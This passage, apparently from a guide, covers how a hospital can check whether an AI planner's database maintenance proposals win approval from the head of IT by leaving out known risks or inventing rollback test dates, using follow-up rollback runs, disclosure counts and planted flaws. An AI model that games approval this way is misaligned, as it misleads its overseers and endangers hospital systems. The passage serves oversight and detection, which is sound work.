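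| Follow-up | Runs the rollback from randomly chosen approved plans on a copy of the database | Rollbacks fail as often as before, or more often, while approval rises |
| Disclosure count | Lists the known risks left in each plan and checks which ones the proposal mentions | The share mentioned falls while approval rises |

The results can also show what to fix. If the head of IT misses a removed rollback test late on Thursday but catches a similar one on Monday morning, the hospital should send them fewer proposals. If the head of IT misses it on both days and the engineer finds it, the head of IT needs access to the maintenance log. If the plain format makes no difference to the scores but the disclosure count falls, the planner is gaining from omissions. A rule about plain writing won't help with that, so the form should ask for the date of the last rollback test.

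Small samples can mislead in either direction. If the head of IT catches eight of ten planted flaws in January and six of ten in June, the difference could easily be chance, so the hospital should combine several months of results before drawing a conclusion. But if it finds even one invented test date in the planner's real proposals, it should immediately stop training and check the earlier proposals.
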